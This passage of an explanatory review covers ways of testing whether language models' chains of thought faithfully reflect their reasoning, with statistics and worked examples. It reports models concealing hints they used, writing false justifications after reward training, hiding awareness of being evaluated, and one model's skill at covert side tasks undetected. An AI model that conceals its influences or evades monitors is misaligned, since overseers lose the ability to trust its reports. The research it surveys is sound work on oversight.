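Both correlations become harder to interpret when few insertions change the answer. For Qwen 2.5 on ComVE, only 1.4% did. Suppose 20 of 1,000 insertions change a model's answer. Its brief explanations mention 10 of those 20 inserted words and 49 of the other 980. Its long explanations mention 18 of the 20 and 294 of the 980.

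| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 0.27 |
| Long | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 0.18 |

The long explanations separate the two groups of words better, but the correlation is higher for the brief ones. This is because there are so many uninfluential words that each extra percentage point of unnecessary mentions adds almost ten words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* proposes asking the model for explanations of several lengths, plotting the two percentages against each other, and measuring the area under the line through the points. An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about influence, and an area of 1 means that they separate the two groups perfectly. The two rows above give an area of 0.85.

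Larger models did better on every measure in that study. But the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, where people would usually accept a model's real reason for its answer. The paper warns that its results may not apply when people would object to the real reason.

### Hints at the answer

Random adjectives seldom change a strong model's answer, so other tests insert a hint that points to a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the hints shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the hints.

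In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, mentioned hints that they had used. One hint said that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, another put the answer in fake metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. On average across the hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

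Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint marks "fish" as the food that increases cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

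The figures of 25% and 39% are for models from early 2025, and other models give very different results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three commercial models wrong hints on medical questions. Claude chose the hinted answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two almost never did. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, and their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

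The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may instead omit it because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The lower figure is the relevant one for products that show users only the final answer.

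### From counts to a rate

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions, each with a hint at an option other than the model's original answer. Forty answers switch to the hinted option, and 12 of the 40 explanations mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 12/40, or 30%. The other 160 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the hint influenced those answers.

The sample size is therefore 40, not 200. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 45% for the 30% rate. The estimate becomes less precise as a model gets better at resisting hints, because fewer cases count. If the next version of the model follows only 10 hints and mentions three of them, its rate is also 30%, but the interval widens to about 11% to 60%.

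A useful measure is the share of all questions on which a hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't acknowledge it. This happened on 28 of 200 questions (14%) for the first version and on seven (3.5%) for the second. The acknowledgement rate is the same for both versions, but users of the second would get far fewer answers influenced by something the explanation doesn't mention.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the evaluator asks each question with six different hints, the six results are related, and treating them as separate questions makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole questions, with all their hints, avoids this problem.

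Some answers would have switched without the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues correct for this by looking at switches to options that the hint didn't point to. Suppose every question has four options. Apart from the original answer and the hinted one, two remain. If 16 answers switched to one of those two, that is eight per option, so about eight of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well:

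corrected rate = mentions / (switches to the hinted option − switches to other options / number of other options)

This gives 12 / (40 − 16/2), or 37.5%.

The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct. A correct hint can change the answer only if the model got the question wrong at first, and a model that tries again sometimes finds the right answer without using the hint. Chance switches then favour the hinted option, and the formula removes too few of them. A more direct check is to ask the question several more times without the hint and drop the question if the hinted answer ever appears.

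### Do hints still work?

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model used hints much less than earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings. Later cards said that the company's best faithfulness tests were unworkable on recent models because they relied on bad behaviour that these models no longer regularly showed.

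In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated the hint test on thirty models, ten of them versions of Claude. The test used exam questions from many subjects and graduate-level science questions, with six types of hint. Every model followed some hints. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the older ones in Chen and colleagues' study, but much more often than the system cards implied.

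The effect on the model's answers depended heavily on the type of hint. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a wrong answer suggested by the user had almost no effect. When a black square marked the correct option in ten worked examples and then a wrong option in the real question, the model changed its answer on 24% of questions. Code that appeared to leak the grading rule had the largest effect. An evaluator who tested only the user's suggestion would have concluded that the model no longer follows hints.

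Redwood also found that models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones but acknowledged them more often, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which required the chain of thought to rely on the hint as well as mention it. A model can mention a correct hint and also reach the answer by sound reasoning, which makes its reliance on the hint hard to judge. When Redwood counted mentions alone, the median gap fell to 21 points. When it instead dropped the questions that a model got right at least once in five attempts without the hint, the gap fell to 19 points. All thirty models still showed a gap after either adjustment, but Redwood did not apply both together.

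An earlier study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, found a more extreme version of this pattern. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions wrong hints more often because they conflict with its own working. Whatever the cause, a test that uses only wrong hints will probably overestimate how often a model acknowledges correct ones.

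Redwood could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than reported and acknowledged them far more often. Hosting is an unlikely cause, because results from two companies that host the model differed by no more than chance would explain. The difference in acknowledgement may come from the language model that judged the texts. The rate was close to the published one when Claude 3 Opus, an older model, was the judge, but much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same texts. Redwood found no explanation for the difference in how often the model followed hints.

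Redwood's results need some caution too. Most of the newer models provide only a summary of their chain of thought, which may leave out an acknowledgement that the full version contained. People designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them. The report's author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

Redwood expected Anthropic to correct the earlier statements. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe other tests of the chain of thought:

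- **April:** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for hidden messages in the chain of thought. Anthropic trained one copy of the model on its original reasoning texts and another on paraphrases. The copies did about equally well at mathematics, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information. The card adds that the model may still leave out things that a monitor would need to know.
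- **June:** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on how well people can monitor the chain of thought. It includes tests of whether the model can control what it writes there, and findings from the UK's AI Security Institute.
- **September:** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the control tests again. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its chain of thought and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

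Neither the June nor the September card lists a hint test among its sections. The control tests measure whether a model can leave a fact out of its reasoning when told to. A model that can do this may still mention hints without that instruction, so the control tests don't measure the same thing as a hint test.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that the judge can matter as much as the model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested this on 10,276 cases in which one of the 12 models from *Lie to Me* had switched to a wrong hinted answer. Three methods scored the same texts:

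- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a vote among three language models whenever it found nothing, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The keyword search's figure of 74.4% is uncertain because its rates for the separate hint types average 81.9%. The other two methods' rates don't have this inconsistency. Their 95% intervals are narrow, at 81.9% to 83.3% and 68.8% to 70.6%, because the sample is large. These intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of method, and the 13-point gap between the two methods is many times wider than either interval. The interval of 18% to 45% in the earlier example doesn't include that uncertainty either.

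The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and vote (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). A team choosing between these two models by acknowledgement rate would have picked a different one depending on the method.

The disagreement was concentrated in two types of hint:

| Hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
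|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model appears to have given this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The model has unauthorized access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For suggested answers, the search and vote accepted 883 texts that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the search and vote rejected. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of all suggested-answer cases. If each had accepted texts at random at its own rate, they would have agreed on 53.7%.

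A text can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. Suppose a professor suggests B and a model switches its answer to B. One chain of thought mentions the professor's view, works through all four options, and concludes that B is correct on the merits. Another describes B and C as equally convincing and gives the professor's suggestion as the reason for choosing B. A keyword search accepts both because both mention the hint, while a strict judge accepts only the second because it says the answer depended on the hint.

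The first text mentions the hint, but it is misleading because the model chose a different answer without the hint. A mention may be enough for people who read the reasoning to spot suspicious material in the input, but it isn't enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis has independent support, because the text presents an answer taken from the hint as the result of the model's own analysis.

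Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct, and recommends reporting the range across several, along with the full instructions given to any language model judge. Acknowledgement rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same judge and the same definition.

### Omitted influences and invented reasons

These tests can find an influence that the explanation left out, but only if the evaluator thought to insert it. Suppose a loan model relies on the applicant's postcode and never mentions it. A test with hints from professors would not reveal this, and the model could get a perfect score by acknowledging every hint. Anthropic's June card gives a real example of an unmentioned influence. Measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity showed signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated, and it didn't always write this down.

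The tests also fail to detect invented reasons. An explanation that mentions the hint will pass even if it adds three arguments that played no part in the answer. The inserted-word test is even less strict because it only checks whether the word appears. Siegel and colleagues note that it would not penalize an illogical explanation that happened to contain the right words.

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a second test, which builds a new input from the reasons stated in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one example, the original text describes many people talking outside a building, and the statement is that they are chatting before going in to work. The model answers that the statement is open, and its explanation is that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When the evaluator gives it "People are talking" as the text and "They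 are having a chat" as the statement, the model answers that the text supports the statement, which contradicts its explanation.

On ComVE, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test, depending on the model. The test is hard to apply more widely because a program has to turn a free-text explanation into a valid input. On e-SNLI, where many explanations follow fixed templates, the conversion worked for only 39% to 45% of the inputs. The new input may also differ so much from the original that the answer changes for some other reason. Editing the chain of thought is another way to check whether the stated reasons affected the answer.

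### Edits that the model proposes

The evaluator can also ask the model which change would alter its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on film reviews and on e-SNLI. The model classifies a text, makes the smallest edit that it expects to change the classification, and then classifies the edited text in a separate conversation. The edit is a kind of explanation because it implies that the words it changed were responsible for the original answer. Scoring the edit doesn't require a judge, because the evaluator only has to check whether the classification changed.

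Larger models succeeded far more often. This table shows how often the edit reversed the answer under the simplest instructions.

| Models | Film reviews, smallest model | Film reviews, largest model | e-SNLI, smallest model | e-SNLI, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1 and 70 billion parameters) | 3% | 82% | 22% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 72 billion parameters) | 17% | 94% | 53% | 94% |

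Across all ten models and three sets of instructions, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

Under one set of instructions, the model had to list the words that had caused its answer and then edit only those. The edits were usually smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked in the texts. But compared with the simplest instructions, the success rate rose in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and fell in 9, including all four with the two largest Qwen models. The instructions therefore made the explanations more plausible but not consistently more faithful.

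A successful edit shows that the change was enough to reverse the answer, but not that a smaller change would have failed or that the model relied on every word it replaced. In an example from the study's instructions, a model turns a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" and unengaging into one that calls it "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That rewrite would reverse the answer of almost any competent classifier, and a model could write it from general knowledge of film reviews, without any knowledge of how it makes its own decisions. To test whether the model used such self-knowledge, an evaluator could have another model of similar ability edit the same reviews. If those edits reverse the first model's answers just as often, the first model's success shows only that it can write a convincing opposite review.

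## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model wrote?

A model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought, even though the model can read it while answering. The model might settle on option D as soon as it reads the question, write four sentences of argument, and then give the same answer it would have given without them. To test for this, an evaluator can edit the chain of thought and let the model answer again. This requires the full chain of thought, not a summary.

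### Four edits

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four edits that most later studies have adapted.

| Edit | Procedure | Expected result if the answer depends on the written steps | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keep only the first few sentences, then ask for the answer | The answer often changes | The model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasons |
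| Mistake | Put an error in one sentence, let the model continue from there, then ask for the answer | The answer often changes | The model ignores what it wrote |
| Paraphrase | Reword the text without changing its meaning, let the model continue, then ask for the answer | The answer stays the same | The wording carries information that readers can't see |
| Filler | Replace the text with dots | Accuracy falls to its level without reasoning | The model benefits from the extra computation, not from the written steps |

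In one of the study's problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. After another language model changed the 24% to 20%, the model continued the reasoning and got 6%, which wasn't among the options. Its final answer changed to 4.67%, so the answer depended on the written reasoning. At least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible. The rest may not have been real errors, which would make the answers look less dependent on the reasoning than they were.

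Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information. The test works only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning. In a later study, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, October 2026), paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as inserted mistakes did, and the researchers counted the paraphrases as corruptions of the text.

Filler dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks Lanham and colleagues used, so extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, perhaps because a long row of dots is an out-of-distribution input. Later studies often check instead whether filler changes the answer, which is nearly the same test as removing all of the reasoning.

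### The area over the truncation curve

Truncation gives a result for every sentence at which the evaluator cuts the text. Lanham and colleagues combine these results into an area, much as the mean drop does for removed features. For chains of one length, it is roughly:

area = average, over all cuts, of (1 − share of answers that match the answer given after the full text)

Suppose a model writes four-sentence chains. With no reasoning, its answer matches the final one 40% of the time. After one, two, three and four sentences, the match rate rises to 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. The area is the average of the rates at which the answers differ (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0), which is 0.30. A model that never changed its answer would score 0. The overall score weights the area for each chain length by the share of chains with that length. The same calculation works for mistakes inserted at different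 points.

The table shows four of the eight tasks, all done by a model with 175 billion parameters.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

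On LogiQA, reasoning changed many of the model's answers but barely improved its accuracy, so answers can depend on the written reasoning even when it does little to make them correct. On ARC Easy, the model almost always gave the same answer with or without its reasoning.

Larger models depended less on the reasoning they wrote. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on written steps mainly when it can't solve the problem without them.

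### Three responses to an error

An inserted mistake can leave the answer unchanged for two quite different reasons. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, March 2026) includes a problem about three people's money. Patricia has $60, which is three times as much as Jethro, and Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as Jethro. Jethro therefore has $20, Carmen has 40 − 7 = $33, and the total is $113. The researchers changed Carmen's line to "40 − 7 = 89" and let models continue. A model can respond in three ways:

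| Response | How the text continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error | 20 + 33 + 60 = 113 | 113 |
| Corrects it openly | Carmen has 33, not 89, so 20 + 33 + 60 = 113 | 113 |
| Carries it into the answer | 20 + 89 + 60 = 169 | 169 |

Gemini 3 Flash openly corrected the error and labeled it a typo. Mistral Large was a borderline case because it wrote that it would correct any mistakes and then used the right figure, but never identified the wrong one. In another problem, GPT-4o mini carried an error into its answer, using 54 buttons instead of 56 and getting a final count of 27 instead of 28.

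A score based only on whether the answer changed treats ignored and corrected errors the same. Suppose one model ignores 90 out of 100 errors, another openly corrects 90, and both carry the other ten into their answers. Both score 10%. The second model is penalized for checking its reasoning carefully, even though its corrections show that it read the altered steps and its answers may depend entirely on the corrected text.

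Telling the two responses apart requires reading the continuation. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (September 2026) had a language model do this with four different sets of instructions. Depending on the instructions, the model classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the same 15,336 continuations as ignoring the error. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, so the distinction is clear enough for people. They agreed with the study's own three-way labels on only 76%, mostly because the automatic labeling marked too many continuations as open corrections.

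### Five kinds of corruption

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had 13 models continue partial solutions to school mathematics problems, once from the correct version and once from a corrupted one. They tested five types of corruption, with 100 problems for each.

| Corruption | Average fall in accuracy | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 18.0 points | 58 points |
| Changed units, such as 14,400 seconds for 240 minutes | 8.6 points | 33 points |
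| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 points | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 points | 6 points |

Wrong arithmetic lowered the scores of small models the most. Ministral 3B lost 58 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 56, while GPT 5.2 lost 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained one. With 100 problems, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

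Some of the small effects have simple causes. The correct equation stayed in the text before the false one, so the model could still use the right figure. The unit changes were mathematically valid, and some questions didn't say which unit the answer should be in, so a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong.

The partial solutions came from the dataset, not from the models. The study therefore measures how well models cope with faulty text from elsewhere, and a small fall in accuracy counts as a success. In Lanham and colleagues' test, unchanged answers would instead be a sign that the reasoning didn't matter. An evaluator has to decide which property to measure before deciding whether unchanged answers should raise or lower the score.

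### Harder questions

Jia and Mu studied how the answer's dependence on the written reasoning changes with difficulty. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, cut everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, based on 21,238 continuations. The split between ignored and corrected errors depends on the judge's instructions.

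| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Ignored | Corrected | Carried into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The three sets differ in both difficulty and type of alteration, since GSM8K had altered numbers and the other two had altered statements. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations of dataset and alteration. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Altered statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K and 18.6% on the multistep arithmetic.

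Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their regression explains, and the kind of edit accounts for 0.8%. The kind of edit mattered much more on multistep arithmetic, where altering a number did more than three times as much damage as altering a statement. On logic and counting tasks, where the altered numbers were often irrelevant, they did slightly less damage than altered statements. An evaluator who used only one kind of edit could badly underestimate how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

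The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and the edits were the same. The share of errors carried into the answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Errors placed early in the text also affected the answer more often than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%).

On hard questions, any edit might lead a model to a wrong answer, whatever the edit said. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words, which suggests that the models followed the errors. A harmless edit of the same length would be a more direct control. Their automatic scoring also missed some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample from that benchmark, people found carried errors in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. The order of the three question sets stayed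 the same, but the gaps between them narrowed.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more strongly. It carried 12.4% of errors into its answers on GSM8K and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length carried far fewer, between 2.7% and 16.8%, and its rate didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

### The same questions in other languages

If a model relies on written reasoning when it can't recall the answer, dependence should be greater in languages it has seen less of. Resck and colleagues tested this with 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. The four models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. One of the edits replaced a single word with its opposite, such as "from" with "to". The main score was the relative fall in the probability of the original answer:

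fall = log(probability before) − log(probability after)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 scores 0.41, even if the answer stays the same.

On questions that test knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, the edit lowered the answer's probability by more than about 1% in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. That threshold is low, but the answer itself also changed more often in Yoruba. Among knowledge questions that a model answered validly in both languages, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. The gap was smaller for mathematics and logic, at 73 and 40, perhaps because those answers need working out in any language.

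Across the eight languages, answers depended more on the written reasoning in languages where average confidence was lower (a correlation of −0.97). Within a language, the correlation was about zero, so a team can't use low confidence to identify which individual answers relied on the reasoning.

The evidence from Yoruba is limited because only 35% of Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% in English. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions stayed in the same direction when the researchers restricted the data in four ways, but it shrank by at least half and was no longer statistically significant under three of the restrictions.

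### Through the reasoning or straight from the question

A question can affect the answer through the written reasoning, or directly, because the model can still read the question when it answers. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the two routes separately. They paired each question with a similar one that has a different answer. "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", and GPT-4 wrote reasoning for each version. They then swapped either the reasoning or the question:

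controlled indirect effect = accuracy(Vulcan question, Vulcan reasoning) − accuracy(Vulcan question, Neptune reasoning)

controlled direct effect = accuracy(Vulcan question, Vulcan reasoning) − accuracy(Neptune question, Vulcan reasoning)

An answer counts as accurate if it is "no", the correct answer to the Vulcan question. A model that follows the written reasoning will switch to "yes" when given the reasoning about Neptune, which raises the indirect effect. The direct effect rises if the model ignores the reasoning and switches its answer when the question changes.

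Suppose that, across many questions, accuracy is 80% when the question and reasoning match, 30% when the reasoning is swapped, and 70% when the question is swapped. Swapping the reasoning lowers accuracy by 50 points (the indirect effect), and swapping the question lowers it by 10 (the direct effect), so the answers depend mostly on the written reasoning. The two effects come from separate experiments and need not add up to any particular total.

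ChatGPT's indirect effect was 57.8 points on school mathematics and its direct effect was 16.6. On yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, the effects were 2.6 and 13.6. Llama 2 7B Chat hardly used the reasoning even in mathematics, where its indirect effect was 1.4 points and its direct effect was 36.7.

Using reasoning written by GPT-4 makes the models comparable, but it tests whether a model follows another model's text rather than its own. Paul and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on reasoning that each had written itself. In mathematics, the indirect effect was 21 points for GPT-4 and 56 for ChatGPT. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often judged the swapped steps to be wrong and openly corrected them, which accounts for part of its lower score. Swapping also creates mismatches that rarely occur in ordinary use. When a question about Vulcan comes with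 reasoning about Neptune, a model can sensibly answer the question rather than follow the reasoning.

One way to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning is to block the direct route from the question to the answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow its reasoning and then prevents it from reading the question while it writes the answer. Across three models and four sets of questions, this raised faithfulness scores by an average of 37% over the best competing methods. Some of that gain may come from training on swapped reasoning, which closely resembles the test for the indirect effect. The block is also incomplete, because the model processed its reasoning while the question was still visible. Its internal record of the reasoning can therefore contain details of the question that aren't in the text.

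### Removing a step from the model's weights

Deleting a fact from the text doesn't delete it from the model. If a chain of thought includes "rest is good for health" and an evaluator removes that sentence, the model may still know the fact and use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the weights instead:

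1. Have the model write a chain of thought, and split it into sentences.
2. For one sentence, train a copy of the model to make its content words less likely.
3. Ask the copy the same question and have it answer without any reasoning.
4. Repeat this with a fresh copy for every other sentence.

The chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer. Each step also gets its own score:

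step score = probability of the original answer before unlearning − probability afterwards

Three checks test whether the change was precise. The unlearned sentence should become less likely, answers to 20 other questions should stay the same, and accuracy on a general exam shouldn't fall. Across four small models and four sets of questions, the sentence's probability fell by between 19% and 72% on average. About 95% to 99% of the other answers stayed the same, and exam accuracy hardly changed.

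Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, it changed the answer more often than inserting mistakes did. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of chains and inserted mistakes changed it for 16.2%. Tutek and colleagues call their result a lower bound on dependence, because unlearning can fail to remove the fact, or the model can reach the answer another way.

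Chance can also raise the figure. If each round of unlearning changes 3% of unrelated answers and each chain has five sentences, about 14% of chains would have at least one changed answer even if no sentence mattered. The evaluator could measure this effect by unlearning unrelated sentences of the same length and asking the original question again.

The steps with high scores were often not the ones that people thought supported the answer. In a sample of 100, the correlation between the scores and people's judgments was only 0.15, another case in which faithfulness and plausibility differed.

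The method requires access to the weights and a separate round of training for every sentence. It applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it excludes questions where the reasoning changed the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) points out that the method also works poorly for mathematics and code. Making "7" or "+" less likely doesn't erase one step of a calculation, and it can damage many others.

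Sun and colleagues tested whether unlearning and text edits measure the same thing. They trained three models to do better on one measure and checked whether the others improved. Training on a text edit improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on unlearning improved text-based scores in 47 of 55 (85%). They conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target, but the two rates are nearly equal, and the second excludes one model's results for one training method. Most gains were small, often 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

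Scores on the four text edits agreed less with one another, since training on one edit improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases. Training models to react to mistakes worsened their paraphrase scores in 8 of 12 cases, which makes sense because a model that reacts strongly to any change in the text will also react to harmless rewording. Averaging the four scores would hide this conflict.

### Unused but accurate, used but incomplete

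Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 internally by adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, and then writes down exactly those steps. Cutting the text or replacing it with dots leaves the answer at 95, so the tests detect no dependence even though the explanation is accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer can still be faithful, and Jia and Mu say the same about ignored errors. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model can reach it without the text, which may still be accurate.

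The opposite case, in which an explanation passes without mentioning the hint that influenced it, is more worrying. If a hint leads a model to write a false argument for B and the model then relies on that argument, inserting a mistake can change the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applied the filler test to such explanations, which had failed a hint test. It replaced each chain with a single "..." and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. According to its subtitle, a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable if "faithful" means that the model used the text, but the text still leaves out why the model argued for that answer.

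The answer may also depend on only one line of the reasoning. A model that copies its answer from "so the correct option is D" will often change its answer when an evaluator cuts that sentence, even if nothing earlier in the text led to D. To test whether the answer depends on the earlier steps, the evaluator has to alter one of them, let the model write the rest again, and check whether the later steps and the answer follow from the altered step.

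## Do these tests measure faithfulness, and how do they compare with other tests of it?

Two tests of the same explanation can give opposite results. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used four attribution methods to explain a classifier's rating of the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first and occlusion last when they counted how many words they had to remove before the decision changed, but the two swapped places on sufficiency. To find out which test to trust, an evaluator needs pairs of explanations and an independent reason to think that one explanation in each pair is more faithful.

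### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues call the share of such pairs that a test gets right its *diagnosticity*:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the test scores the more faithful explanation higher / all pairs

They used three text datasets and two classifiers, and made 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination. In each pair, one explanation came from an ordinary attribution method and the other was a set of random scores. The table shows four of their six tests.

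| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Most of the test's failures are ties, which is why its 8.1% is so far below the 50% that random guessing would get. Removing one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

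Random scores are also a weak baseline, because a test that can tell LIME from noise might still score a plausible but wrong explanation above a correct one. The ordinary method is not always better than random, either. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, plain gradients did no better than random pixels. Diagnosticity also varies between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports only 0.394 for a normalized form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Versions that account for the size of each word's score reached 0.529 and 0.462.

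### Same answer, different reasons

Random text is too obviously wrong to serve as the unfaithful half of a pair of written explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made better pairs by changing the facts that a model relies on. In their example, the question is whether Paris is the capital of France. They edit one copy of the model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer "No", for different reasons. "Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore a faithful explanation for the Berlin copy, and "London is the capital of France" is an unfaithful one. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which a test gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

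causal diagnosticity = share of pairs in which score(Berlin explanation, Berlin copy) > score(London explanation, Berlin copy)

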